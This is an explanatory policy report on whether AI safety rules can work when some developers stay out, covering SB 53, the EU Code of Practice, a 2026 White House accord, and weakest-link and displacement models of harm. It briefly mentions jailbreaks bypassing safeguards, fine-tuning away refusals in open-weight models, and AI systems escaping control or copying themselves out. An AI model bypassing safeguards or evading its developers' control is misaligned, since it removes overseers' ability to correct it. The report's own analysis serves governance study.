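# Whether a safety rule can be universally enforced when some developers will not adopt it

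## What would make a safety rule universal?

A safety rule is a requirement meant to prevent harm from a technology. Some safety rules are laws, some are contract clauses, and some are public promises that a company is free to drop. A rule becomes universal when it holds for everyone who could cause the harm. This rarely happens by agreement alone. In shipping, ozone-depleting chemicals and petrol, some states or firms adopted a rule while others carried on as before. The same difficulty now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), because companies in the United States, China and Europe build systems with overlapping abilities but are subject to different laws and have made different promises.

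An adopter is a developer that has accepted a given rule, and a holdout is a developer (or, for a treaty, a state) that has not. The same firm can be an adopter of one rule and a holdout on another.

### Frontier developers, open weights and safety frameworks

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's 2025 statute on these developers, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model more precisely as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the statute, anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer.

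Many developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights instead, so anyone can download, run and alter the models.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. That November, its chief executive described the core of it to governments as an if-then rule: if a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not release it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place (Amodei (2023), *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research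 organisation that evaluates AI models.

All twelve policies describe safeguards on released models, but METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in only nine and conditions for halting development in only eight. Every developer in the world could therefore publish a safety framework without the rule "stop if the safeguards are inadequate" becoming universal.

### Accepting, building in, complying, enforcing

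When people say a company "has" a safety rule, such as a rule that AI models must refuse to help with cyberattacks, they may mean any of four things.

1. The developer accepts the rule, for instance by signing a code that contains it.
2. The developer builds the rule into its system. It trains the model to decline such requests, or adds a filter that screens them.
3. The developer complies: the system that people actually use refuses as reliably as the rule demands.
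4. Someone other than the developer enforces the rule, which means checking the system and being able to impose a penalty or block it.

A company can sign a safety code and still release a model that writes attack software for anyone who asks. The European Union allowed for a gap between signing and complying in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 that helps developers show they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories might need time to put every measure in place, and the Commission's AI Office would not necessarily treat a delay as a broken commitment. That seems reasonable for a new code, but it means that a signature, at least in the early months, was evidence of little more than an intention to comply.

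A developer can also train a model to refuse and still fall short of the rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted in its November 2025 update that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. A model with such safeguards would satisfy a rule that developers must train their models to refuse, but not a rule that models must refuse. Under Anthropic's original framework, once a model could meaningfully help cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear catastrophe, the released version was never to give out the dangerous information, even to world experts trying to extract it. Amodei conceded that this would take research breakthroughs.

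Even if a model reliably refuses, the public has only the developer's word for it unless an outsider has the power to check, and the developer can loosen the refusal in the next version. In 2023, the person responsible for compliance with Anthropic's framework was an Anthropic officer who reported to a trust whose members had no financial stake in the company. That is a real check, but the company designed it. Laws may also not be enforceable at first. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them by demanding information, inspecting models or ordering a recall were not due to start until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Inspectors are also scarce. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation,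 calls for independent bodies to confirm that developers meet their standards, but acknowledges that no private market for this kind of checking exists yet.

California's statute is unusually explicit about the separate steps. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, and the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation if it does not. But the statute lists the topics a framework must address and leaves most of the content to the company. If a developer's framework included a firm promise that its models would refuse to help with cyberattacks, California could hold it to that promise, but it would have less to enforce if the framework were vaguer.

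Enforcement does not depend on acceptance, because a legislature can bind a company that objected to every clause. This means a developer may not go through the four steps in order.

### How a system ends up outside the rule

Refusal is easiest to see when it is open. In July 2025 Meta announced that it would not sign the EU Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code brought legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta refused only the Code, which is voluntary, and is still bound by the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. The European Commission warns that such a developer may face more requests for information and for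 access to its models. Refusal can also be partial. Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, according to the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Refusing a rule is a poor guide to what a company does in practice. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute had a panel of experts grade nine developers. The Index moved Meta, which had refused to sign the EU Code, up from sixth place to fourth and credited it with a more detailed safety framework. It ranked Mistral, a French developer that had signed the Code, last and recommended that it publish a full framework. These are the judgements of seven reviewers working mostly from public documents, so the exact ranks deserve some caution, but they are enough to show that a developer that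 signs a rule can be less careful than one that refuses.

Other developers have no need to refuse the rule, because it does not reach them. A court can do little to a company that has no staff, assets or sales in its territory. A rule can also have gaps within its own territory. SB 53, for example, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company could therefore owe a duty for its public products but not for a model it builds for a federal agency.

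Some developers fall within a law's jurisdiction but are too small for all of its requirements to apply. Under SB 53, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. Only those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must also write and follow a framework, and only they face the statute's civil penalty. A start-up with a very powerful model but little revenue therefore has some duties under the Act but faces no civil penalty under it for ignoring them. In its findings, the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that this might call for more legislation. A state department must review the definitions every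 year, starting by January 2027.

Other developers accept a rule late, or adopt it only nominally, accepting it without doing what it requires. Critics have cited xAI as an example of both. xAI pledged to publish a safety framework under commitments that governments and companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul in 2024. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI's February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version followed in August 2025, six months after the deadline. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI still had no procedure connecting the danger thresholds in its framework to its decisions about releasing models, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". A late adopter eventually complies, but people use the system without the safeguard until then. Nominal adoption can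 last indefinitely and is harder to spot from outside; xAI, for example, is one of the twelve companies in METR's count.

The last case involves no failure by the developer. Suppose a company accepts the rule on cyberattacks, trains its model to refuse, tests it honestly and publishes the weights. Someone then downloads the model and fine-tunes it, training it further on examples they choose, and the refusals disappear. The download also doesn't include any filter the developer ran on its own servers. *Beyond the Binary* (Centre for Future Generations, 2026) notes that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and that later users can get round its built-in safeguards. Nobody has a list of who holds copies. The person who removed the refusals is also very unlikely to be a large frontier developer as SB 53 defines the term, so the framework duty does not apply to them.

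### The adoption problem

One hope is that good practice will spread by itself. Anthropic has promoted this idea as a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that it can compete while taking precautions, customers and governments come to expect those precautions, and rivals have to match them. Amodei used the phrase at the 2023 summit, where he said he hoped that companies and countries would build on each other's frameworks. But he called the frameworks a prototype for regulation and said that they were no substitute for it.

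Something like the race did happen. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that eleven other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and that these became a foundation for regulation, including in California. It is less clear how much of this was due to competition. Sixteen companies promised governments at Seoul that they would publish frameworks, and four more made the same promise later, so at least some of the eleven had a diplomatic reason to follow Anthropic as well as a commercial one.

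Steven Adler, who led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI according to his biography on the legal site Lawfare (Lawfare's *Steven Adler*), objected in *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (2025) that the idea answers the wrong question, because pressing developers to be safer does not ensure that none of them acts unsafely. He called getting all relevant developers to adopt safe enough practices the "adoption problem". His main example is that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Any models Meta released in between had no such policy behind them, and any of those released with open weights are still in circulation. Adler accepts that competition does some good, since customers complain when a model is unreliable and companies hurry to fix it. He concludes that the race has to be combined with "lifting up the floor", meaning minimum practices that every frontier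 developer must meet.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute is more optimistic about the market. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has itself created strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. This may well be true, and it conflicts with Adler's point less than it first appears to, because Rinehart describes how competition affects the general standard of AI models, while Adler is worried about the developers furthest below that standard.

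It also matters who benefits from the precaution. A customer whose coding assistant deletes the wrong files will look for a more careful product, so the market rewards care. But a refusal to help with cyberattacks protects the customer's potential victims. Most customers will never notice it, some will find it a nuisance when it blocks legitimate security work, and the few who want to do harm will prefer a system without it. The case for waiting on competition looks weak for rules like this one. California's legislature sided with Adler in SB 53. It found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice voluntarily, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so reporting had to become mandatory.

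A mandate closes some gaps better than others. Penalties give late developers a reason to hurry, a legislature can lower a size threshold, and inspectors with access to a company's models and records have a fair chance of finding out whether it has adopted the rule in name only. These measures do little about a developer in a country whose government does not want the rule, or about an altered copy on a private computer. How much those remaining cases matter depends on the kind of harm, because some harms shrink with every developer that adopts the rule, while others can occur if even one system lacks it. Assessing a mandate therefore means working out which gaps leave people exposed and which ones someone other than the developer can correct.

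## How much harm does a rule prevent when only some developers follow it?

If eight of ten companies building advanced AI models adopt a safety rule and the other two refuse, the rule could remove most of the danger or almost none of it, depending on how the companies' efforts combine. Economists studied this problem in areas like flood defence long before it came up for AI.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

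In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described Anarchia, an imaginary round island prone to flooding. In the version in the blog post *flooding and weak link game* (2012), four people each own a stretch of land and decide how much effort to put into a dyke there. The island cannot flood if all four build high dykes, but if one person builds a low dyke, the whole island floods, including the land behind the three high ones.

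Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link case, because only the smallest contribution counts. Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a shared benefit add up. The opposite extreme is the best-shot case, where only the largest contribution counts. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three cases with a city under attack. If the strength of the city's wall depends on the builders' total work, their efforts add up. If attackers can climb over the wall at its lowest point, only the smallest effort counts. If there are several walls and only the highest one matters, only the largest effort counts.

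Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, corrected a diagram from the original paper that had implied that the owner of a lower dyke gains when a neighbour raises a dyke that is already higher. In the weakest-link case, the lowest dyke sets the level of protection for the whole island, so the gain is zero. Each owner has a height beyond which they will not build, whatever the others do, and the island ends up with the lowest of those heights.

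The correction also gives a formula for cases in between. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. If every weight is one, the total is the sum of the contributions. If the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero, the total is the minimum. If the weights fall gradually, every developer's effort counts, but the least careful developer's counts most. For example, if three developers have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, an extra unit of effort by the least careful one adds four times as much protection as the same effort by the most careful. Arce and Sandler (2001) argue in *Transnational public goods* that softened versions of the weakest-link and best-shot cases are common in problems that cross borders, including computer viruses and dyke building.

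Varian mainly asked what people do when nobody coordinates them. If efforts add up, the person who gains most relative to their costs does all the work, and the others benefit without contributing. If only the smallest effort counts, nobody wants to do more than the least motivated person, so that person sets the level for everyone. Adding people whose costs vary makes a system more reliable when efforts add up, because a newcomer may have low costs and do more of the work, but less reliable when only the smallest effort counts, because a newcomer may have high costs and take less care.

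In a weakest-link problem, a developer gains nothing by free-riding, because other developers' care cannot substitute for its own. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that supported this, with the least free-riding in the weakest-link case and the most in the best-shot case. This is somewhat reassuring if a developer is careless because it counts on others to be careful, but much less so if it thinks the danger is exaggerated. Such a developer sees little to gain from care, and on Varian's analysis everyone else is stuck with the level of care it chooses. Varian also found that making people pay for whatever damage occurs is not generally enough in the weakest-link case. A court has to set a standard of due care and charge those who fall below it, which is close to what a safety rule with a stated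 minimum does.

### AI safety as a public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, led from Oxford, applies the idea of a public good to AI. A public good, such as a stable climate, is something that nobody can stop others from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for the rest. AI safety is similar in that a company pays for its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so companies tend to do too little.

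*Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of an online series on modelling AI governance, describes a game in which two developers each decide whether to take a risk. Taking it triples a developer's own payoff but adds an independent one-in-two chance that both get nothing. If both play safe, each gets 1. If only one takes the risk, that developer can expect 1.5, while the one that plays safe can expect 0.5, the lowest expected payoff in the game. If both take it, each can expect 0.75. Taking the risk gives a higher expected payoff whatever the other developer does, so both take it and end up worse off than if they had both played safe.

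Blomquist and colleagues find all three of Hirshleifer's patterns in AI. Shared standards for assessing safety need contributions from many parties. Basic safety measures and monitoring have to reach every country that develops or uses AI, because unsafe development in any one of them could endanger people everywhere. A research breakthrough, such as a way to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, has to happen only once. This last example is weaker, because each developer still has to use the breakthrough, and a holdout may not. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that much safety research makes AI systems more capable, which gives rival states a reason not to share it.

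They also have doubts about calling AI safety a global responsibility, because the label could take pressure off the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems. They advise matching the solution to the problem. If single organisations can put a measure in place effectively, negotiating an international agreement about it may waste time. If a measure needs coordination, concentrating on individual firms is a mistake. Following this advice requires knowing how much a partial rule achieves for each kind of harm.

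### When users can switch to another system

Harm is additive when the total is the sum of the harm each system causes. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to commit fraud with AI models, and every attempt would succeed without a safety rule. Suppose also that 80% of the attempts are made on systems whose developers have adopted a rule, and that the rule stops 90% of those. Of the 800 attempts on these systems, 720 fail and 80 succeed. All 200 attempts on the other systems succeed. That leaves 280 frauds, or 28% of the original harm.

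This assumes that everyone who meets a refusal gives up, but some people will try another model. If half of the 720 stopped attempts succeed elsewhere, there are 360 more frauds and the total is 640. If all of them succeed elsewhere, the total is back to 1,000 and the rule has prevented nothing. The movement of users or activity to systems without the rule is called displacement. The general formula is:

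remaining harm as a share of the original = 1 − c·e·(1 − d)

If a rule covers 80% of attempts and stops 90% of the harm within adopters' systems, the share of harm that remains depends on how many of the stopped attempts succeed elsewhere. It is 28% if none do, 64% if half do, and 100% if all do.

Displacement also reduces how much harm each new adopter prevents. With no displacement, ten more percentage points of coverage prevent nine points of harm. When d is 0.5 they prevent 4.5 points, and when d is 1 they prevent none. At d = 0.5, a rule that covers 80% of attempts prevents only as much harm as one that covers 40% with no displacement.

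The formula is simple enough that it's worth checking where it breaks.

A rule's coverage should be measured as the share of misuse attempts that adopters receive, which can differ a lot from their share of customers. People planning fraud may already prefer developers that haven't adopted the rule. Suppose adopters serve 80% of all customers but receive only half of the fraud attempts, and the rule stops 90% of the attempts they receive. Then 55% of the harm remains, even if nobody switches developers because of the rule.

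The formula also treats a successful attempt as equally harmful on every system. If the holdouts' models are less capable, some displaced attempts will fail, which lowers d, and others will do less damage. In the fraud example, if half of the stopped attempts succeed elsewhere but each does only half as much damage, 46% of the original harm remains instead of 64%. The rule therefore prevents much more harm when models without it are far less capable than the best models with it.

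The share of stopped attempts that succeed elsewhere, d, can depend on coverage, c. One holdout may be enough for everyone to switch to, because a software supplier, unlike suppliers of most products, can serve a very large number of extra users. Suppose that every stopped attempt succeeds elsewhere as long as a single holdout remains. Although total harm is still the sum of the individual frauds, it stays at 100% as coverage climbs to 90% or 99%, and drops to 10% only when the last holdout joins.

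The formula also leaves out how companies outside the rule react to it, and their reaction can make things worse than having no rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents an economic model in which one company builds a general-purpose AI system and specialists adapt it to particular fields. If a regulator imposes a weak safety requirement on the specialists alone, the general-purpose developer can cut its own spending on safety, knowing that the specialists must make up the difference. The finished product can end up less safe than it would have been without regulation. This result is theoretical and concerns weak rules, but it is a good reason to ask whether a rule that binds some developers would lead others to do less about safety.

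### When one failure is enough

For some harms, the number of incidents matters less than whether one happens at all. Suppose each of ten developers has a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster without the rule and a 0.2% chance with it, and that a disaster at one developer doesn't change the chance of a disaster at another.

The total risk is one minus the probability that no developer causes a disaster. Each developer avoids disaster with probability 0.98 without the rule and 0.998 with it. If none of the ten adopts the rule, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18.3%. If eight adopt it, the chance is 1 − (0.998^8 × 0.98^2), or about 5.5%. If all ten do, it is 1 − 0.998^10, or about 2.0%.

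*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the same kind of product in a model of competing AI developers. When the individual risks are small, the product behaves almost like a sum, so each adopter helps by a similar amount. In this example, the first adopter lowers the total risk by about 1.5 percentage points and the last by about 1.8. Eight adopters achieve 79% of what a universal rule would. They would achieve nothing if only the least safe developer mattered, so the product isn't quite the weakest-link formula that people sometimes call it.

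Total risk resembles a weakest link in one way: the adopters cannot make up for the holdouts. With eight adopters, the two holdouts alone create a 4.0% risk, and the total cannot fall below that however careful the other eight are. The resemblance is stronger if one developer is far more dangerous than the rest. If one holdout has a 50% chance of causing a disaster and the other nine developers all adopt the rule, the total falls only from about 58% to 51%.

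The answer also changes if the risks are not independent, as may happen when developers use similar training methods or build on the same components. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) cites the concern that AI agents with shared components could have common vulnerabilities, but found only six papers that linked AI safety and AI ethics on the question of collective safety. In the extreme case, anything that defeats an adopter's safeguards also defeats the holdouts', and all the holdouts fail together. The total risk then equals that of the least safe developer, which is exactly Hirshleifer's minimum. It stays at 2% whether there are no adopters or eight, and falls to 0.2% only when all ten have adopted. The chance of at least one disaster is lower than it would be with independent risks, because the failures happen together, but a partial rule does not reduce it further.

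Jensen and colleagues consider another case, where only the winner of the race to develop the technology can cause a disaster. If all ten developers are equally likely to win, the total risk is the average of their individual risks.

| Developers following the rule | Independent risks | Developers fail together | Only the winner can cause a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
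| Eight of ten | 5.5% | 2.0% | 0.56% |
| All ten | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

If only the winner matters, the risk depends heavily on who is ahead. If the two holdouts have a 50% chance of winning between them, perhaps because they spend less on precautions, the risk with eight adopters rises from 0.56% to 1.1%.

These figures are all for a single year. If the independent risks stayed the same for a decade, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 87% with no adopters, 43% with eight and 18% with ten. Even with two holdouts, the rule would cut the chance of disaster by about half, but the remaining risk would still be too high to call safe.

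In practice the risks would probably change. *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how a developer could justify that its AI systems are safe, calls this kind of formula naive for a company with several systems. If staff caught one system competently trying to copy itself out of the company's control, they would probably watch similar systems more closely. Rival companies learn from each other's near misses less reliably, because the company involved has to tell the others and the holdouts have to listen.

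The number of developers can also grow. With twenty adopters instead of ten, the yearly risk would almost double to 3.9%, even if all of them followed the rule. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a related problem called the unilateralist's curse. If many well-meaning actors each decide for themselves, with imperfect knowledge, whether something is safe to do, adding more of them raises the odds that one will do something harmful by mistake.

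The tenfold reduction from 2% to 0.2% is an assumption too. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the rate of catastrophe. If the rule only halved each adopter's risk, the total risk would be 11.4% with eight adopters and 9.6% with ten. Finding a better rule would then reduce the total far more than persuading the last two companies to adopt this one.

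Partial adoption looks worse when the individual risks are large. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies racing to develop very advanced systems, where a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stand to gain. The rule limits how much of its computing power a company can use to make its systems more capable. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if all three race and 6% if all three follow the strictest limit considered. If only one follows it, the chance falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as when all three do. With milder limits, the share is 28% or 30%.

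These shares are a bit below the one-third suggested by a simple count of companies, even though the two rivals in the model respond by slowing down somewhat. If they had continued at full speed, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 61%. The shares fall short of one-third because the two rivals are dangerous enough to keep the chance of catastrophe high, even after one company's restraint removes nearly a third of the total hazard. Gan calls the numbers illustrative and took the 75% starting point, which is a judgement, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Whatever the exact starting figure, most of the benefit comes from the last few adopters when each holdout is quite likely to cause a disaster.

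### When protection begins at a threshold

Threshold harm falls sharply only once coverage passes a certain level. Vaccination against an infectious disease is a well-known example. R0 is the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a share v of the population is immune, each case infects an average of R0 × (1 − v) others. An outbreak dies out when this number is below one, so the immune share has to be above 1 − 1/R0.

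For a disease with an R0 of 15, within the range usually given for measles, the herd immunity threshold is about 93%. If 80% of people are immune, each case still infects three others on average and the outbreak grows. The immune people are protected, but there are too few of them to protect everyone else. At 95%, each case infects an average of 0.75 others, and even most unvaccinated people are safe because outbreaks soon end.

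This calculation assumes that the vaccine always works and that people mix evenly. If the vaccine makes only 90% of recipients immune, vaccinating everyone still leaves the population short of 93%. Even if a country has 95% immunity overall, one of its towns may have only 60%, and each case there would infect six others. A safety rule has the same problems when its safeguard often fails or when a group of users all rely on the same developer that hasn't adopted it.

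The closest parallel in AI is probably a malicious instruction that spreads between AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as answering email. Suppose that each compromised agent would pass the instruction to five others if none were protected. The spread would die out once more than 80% of agents blocked it. A rule could then protect even the customers of developers that had not adopted it, provided that it covered enough of the agents in use, regardless of how many developers had signed up. If many agents shared a vulnerability, each compromised agent would reach more victims and the threshold would be higher.

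The decision to adopt a rule can also have a threshold. Brookings' *Interdependent security implications for homeland security policy and other areas* gives the example of an airline that screens luggage perfectly but is still at risk because it doesn't inspect bags transferred from other airlines. Screening is therefore less attractive when other airlines don't do it. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) shows that when firms in this position are identical, there are two stable outcomes for a wide range of costs and risks: either all of them invest in protection or none does. If enough firms start to invest, the rest may find it worthwhile to join without being forced to. But AI developers are not identical, and one that sees little danger in its own systems may refuse even after all the others have joined.

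### Which pattern fits which AI harm?

Biased decisions are mostly an additive harm, so a rule in a single country can do a lot of good. Suppose that lenders use AI models to assess loan applications, and a rule requires developers to test whether their models treat some groups unfairly. Each adopter's model then treats its own applicants more fairly, whatever other developers do. Displacement is likely to be small, since applicants don't seek out biased lenders, although a lender might choose an untested model because it is cheaper. Blomquist and colleagues note that many immediate AI safety problems appear first at the local or regional level, and that rules on nuclear, aviation and food safety also started locally or nationally.

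*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that AI risks are global, so coalitions are usually better placed to address them than single companies or countries. This seems too broad, since it doesn't fit harms like biased lending. The same document notes that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, which suggests that a single adopter can often prevent quite a lot of harm.

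Even the harm from biased decisions is only partly additive. An applicant whom one lender wrongly turns down can try others and may need only one fair lender to get the loan, as in Hirshleifer's best-shot case. But if most lenders use the same flawed model, those lenders will all turn the applicant down. A count of unfair decisions would not show whether the applicant could still find a fair lender.

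Cyberattacks are harder to classify. If the concern is the total number of routine attacks, the harm is additive, and how much a partial rule achieves depends mainly on displacement. An amateur may give up after a refusal, while a criminal group will probably try other models until one works. Varian's analysis of attackers and defenders gives some reason to think that d is below one. In his model, an attacker gives up if the cost of attacking, relative to the reward, is too high compared with the cost of defence relative to its value to the defender. A rule that makes attackers spend more time finding a usable model could therefore deter some of them.

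The additive formula is wrong when the concern is one successful attack on a power grid. A determined group with one capable model could be enough to carry it out, so a rule that stops thousands of amateurs may barely change the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that no single actor can solve the problem of AI-enabled cyberattacks and that preventing them requires international cooperation on norms and enforcement. That is right if prevention means reducing serious attacks to nearly zero, but a company or country acting alone can still reduce the number of ordinary attacks.

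Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people can no longer stop it. Blomquist and colleagues place unsafe development in the weakest-link category, and Gan assumes that a catastrophe at one company harms every company. If they are right, any developer with a sufficiently capable system could cause harm to all. How much a rule helps when only some developers follow it then depends on whether the developers' risks are independent, as the calculations for ten developers showed.

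People who accept all of this can still disagree about which developers could cause such a disaster. If only the most advanced systems are dangerous, a rule that covers a few leading companies could be nearly as good as a universal one. Loss of control is arguably also partly a best-shot problem. Gan counts the danger only until AI surpasses human scientists in every field, assuming that such a system, if still under control, could help make its successors safe. A careful company that built such a system first might then protect everyone.

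But this works only if the leader's system is safe and its help reaches the other developers, including those that never wanted the rule. If the help doesn't reach them, each holdout that later builds an equally capable system creates another chance of disaster, however careful the leader was.

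## Which AI developers are outside today's safety rules, and do the others keep them?

When only some developers adopt a safety rule, how much it achieves depends on which ones stay out. In AI, the holdouts differ from one rule to the next. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025 but signed an accord with the White House in 2026. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but did not join the accord.

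The table shows where twelve developers stood in the second half of 2026. The last column gives the overall grade from the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers graded nine of the twelve in July.

| Developer | Safety framework | EU Code of Practice | White House accord | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Signed all | Signed | C+ |
| OpenAI | Published | Signed all | Signed | C |
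| Google | Published | Signed all | Signed | C |
| Meta | Published | Refused | Signed | D+ |
| xAI | Published | Safety chapter only | Signed | F |
| Nvidia | Published | Not on the list | Signed | Not graded |
| Microsoft | Published | Signed all | Did not sign | Not graded |
| Amazon | Published | Signed all | Did not sign | Not graded |
| Mistral | No full framework | Signed all | Did not sign | F |
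| Z.ai | None | Not on the list | Did not sign | D- |
| Alibaba | None | Not on the list | Did not sign | D- |
| DeepSeek | None | Not on the list | Did not sign | F |

Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no published framework and signed neither document. All three are Chinese, so they are still subject to China's AI laws. The Institute's reviewers thought the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected those laws rather than the companies' own initiative on safety.

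### Who has signed what

Twenty companies eventually joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and so promised to publish a safety framework. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Even if all twelve had joined the commitments, the other eight signatories were adopters in name only, because they still had not published a framework ten months after the deadline.

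In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that five leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had since published fuller versions of their frameworks. The three Chinese developers it looked at still had none.

The frameworks also cover different dangers. Nearly all twelve in METR's list address cyberattacks in some form. Four of them (Meta's, G42's, Cohere's and Nvidia's) named neither loss of control nor the automation of AI research, although the Institute later credited Meta with provisions on loss of control. Cohere's framework concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which may be sensible for a company whose models are too limited to escape anyone's control. But such gaps mean that fewer than twelve of these companies have a plan for the worst cases.

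The number of companies that signed the EU Code is also a poor measure of its coverage. About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission revises its list of signatories, and one version names 21 companies that signed all three chapters, plus xAI. Many of them are small or specialised firms. The safety and security chapter concerns only the most advanced models, but the Commission lets companies sign it even if they neither build such a model nor plan to. A better measure of that chapter's coverage is that seven of the twelve developers in the table signed it.

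Meta thought that the Code went beyond the AI Act and refused to sign it, despite the benefits of signing. Signatories get legal certainty that other companies do not, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) explains. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government also disliked the Code and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

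The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, has six signatories: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and an external auditor each check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees both. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

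*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pitched the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it. If the reports are right, Meta turned down a code written by independent experts and then wrote its own, which leaves most of the detail to the companies. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits after very different tests.

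At a December meeting with officials, the signatories agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, but the dates make it easier for outsiders to notice when one does.

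### Open-weight models and the American review

The US government has a separate process for reviewing powerful models before release, and it seems to leave out every open-weight model. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set it up, and on 4 August they presented it to a small group of AI companies. Developers can voluntarily hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the process covers closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

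The exemption for open-weight models is probably real, but it is unofficial and may be temporary. It is hard to confirm because the White House has not published the framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public information comes mostly from anonymous sources, whose accounts agree. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that open models would stay out "at least for now", and notes that the White House did not respond to a request for comment. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would be exempt. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that American open-weight models are exempt too. Xinhua's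 *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which draws on American press reports, adds that an exempt model might still face review later if its abilities jump.

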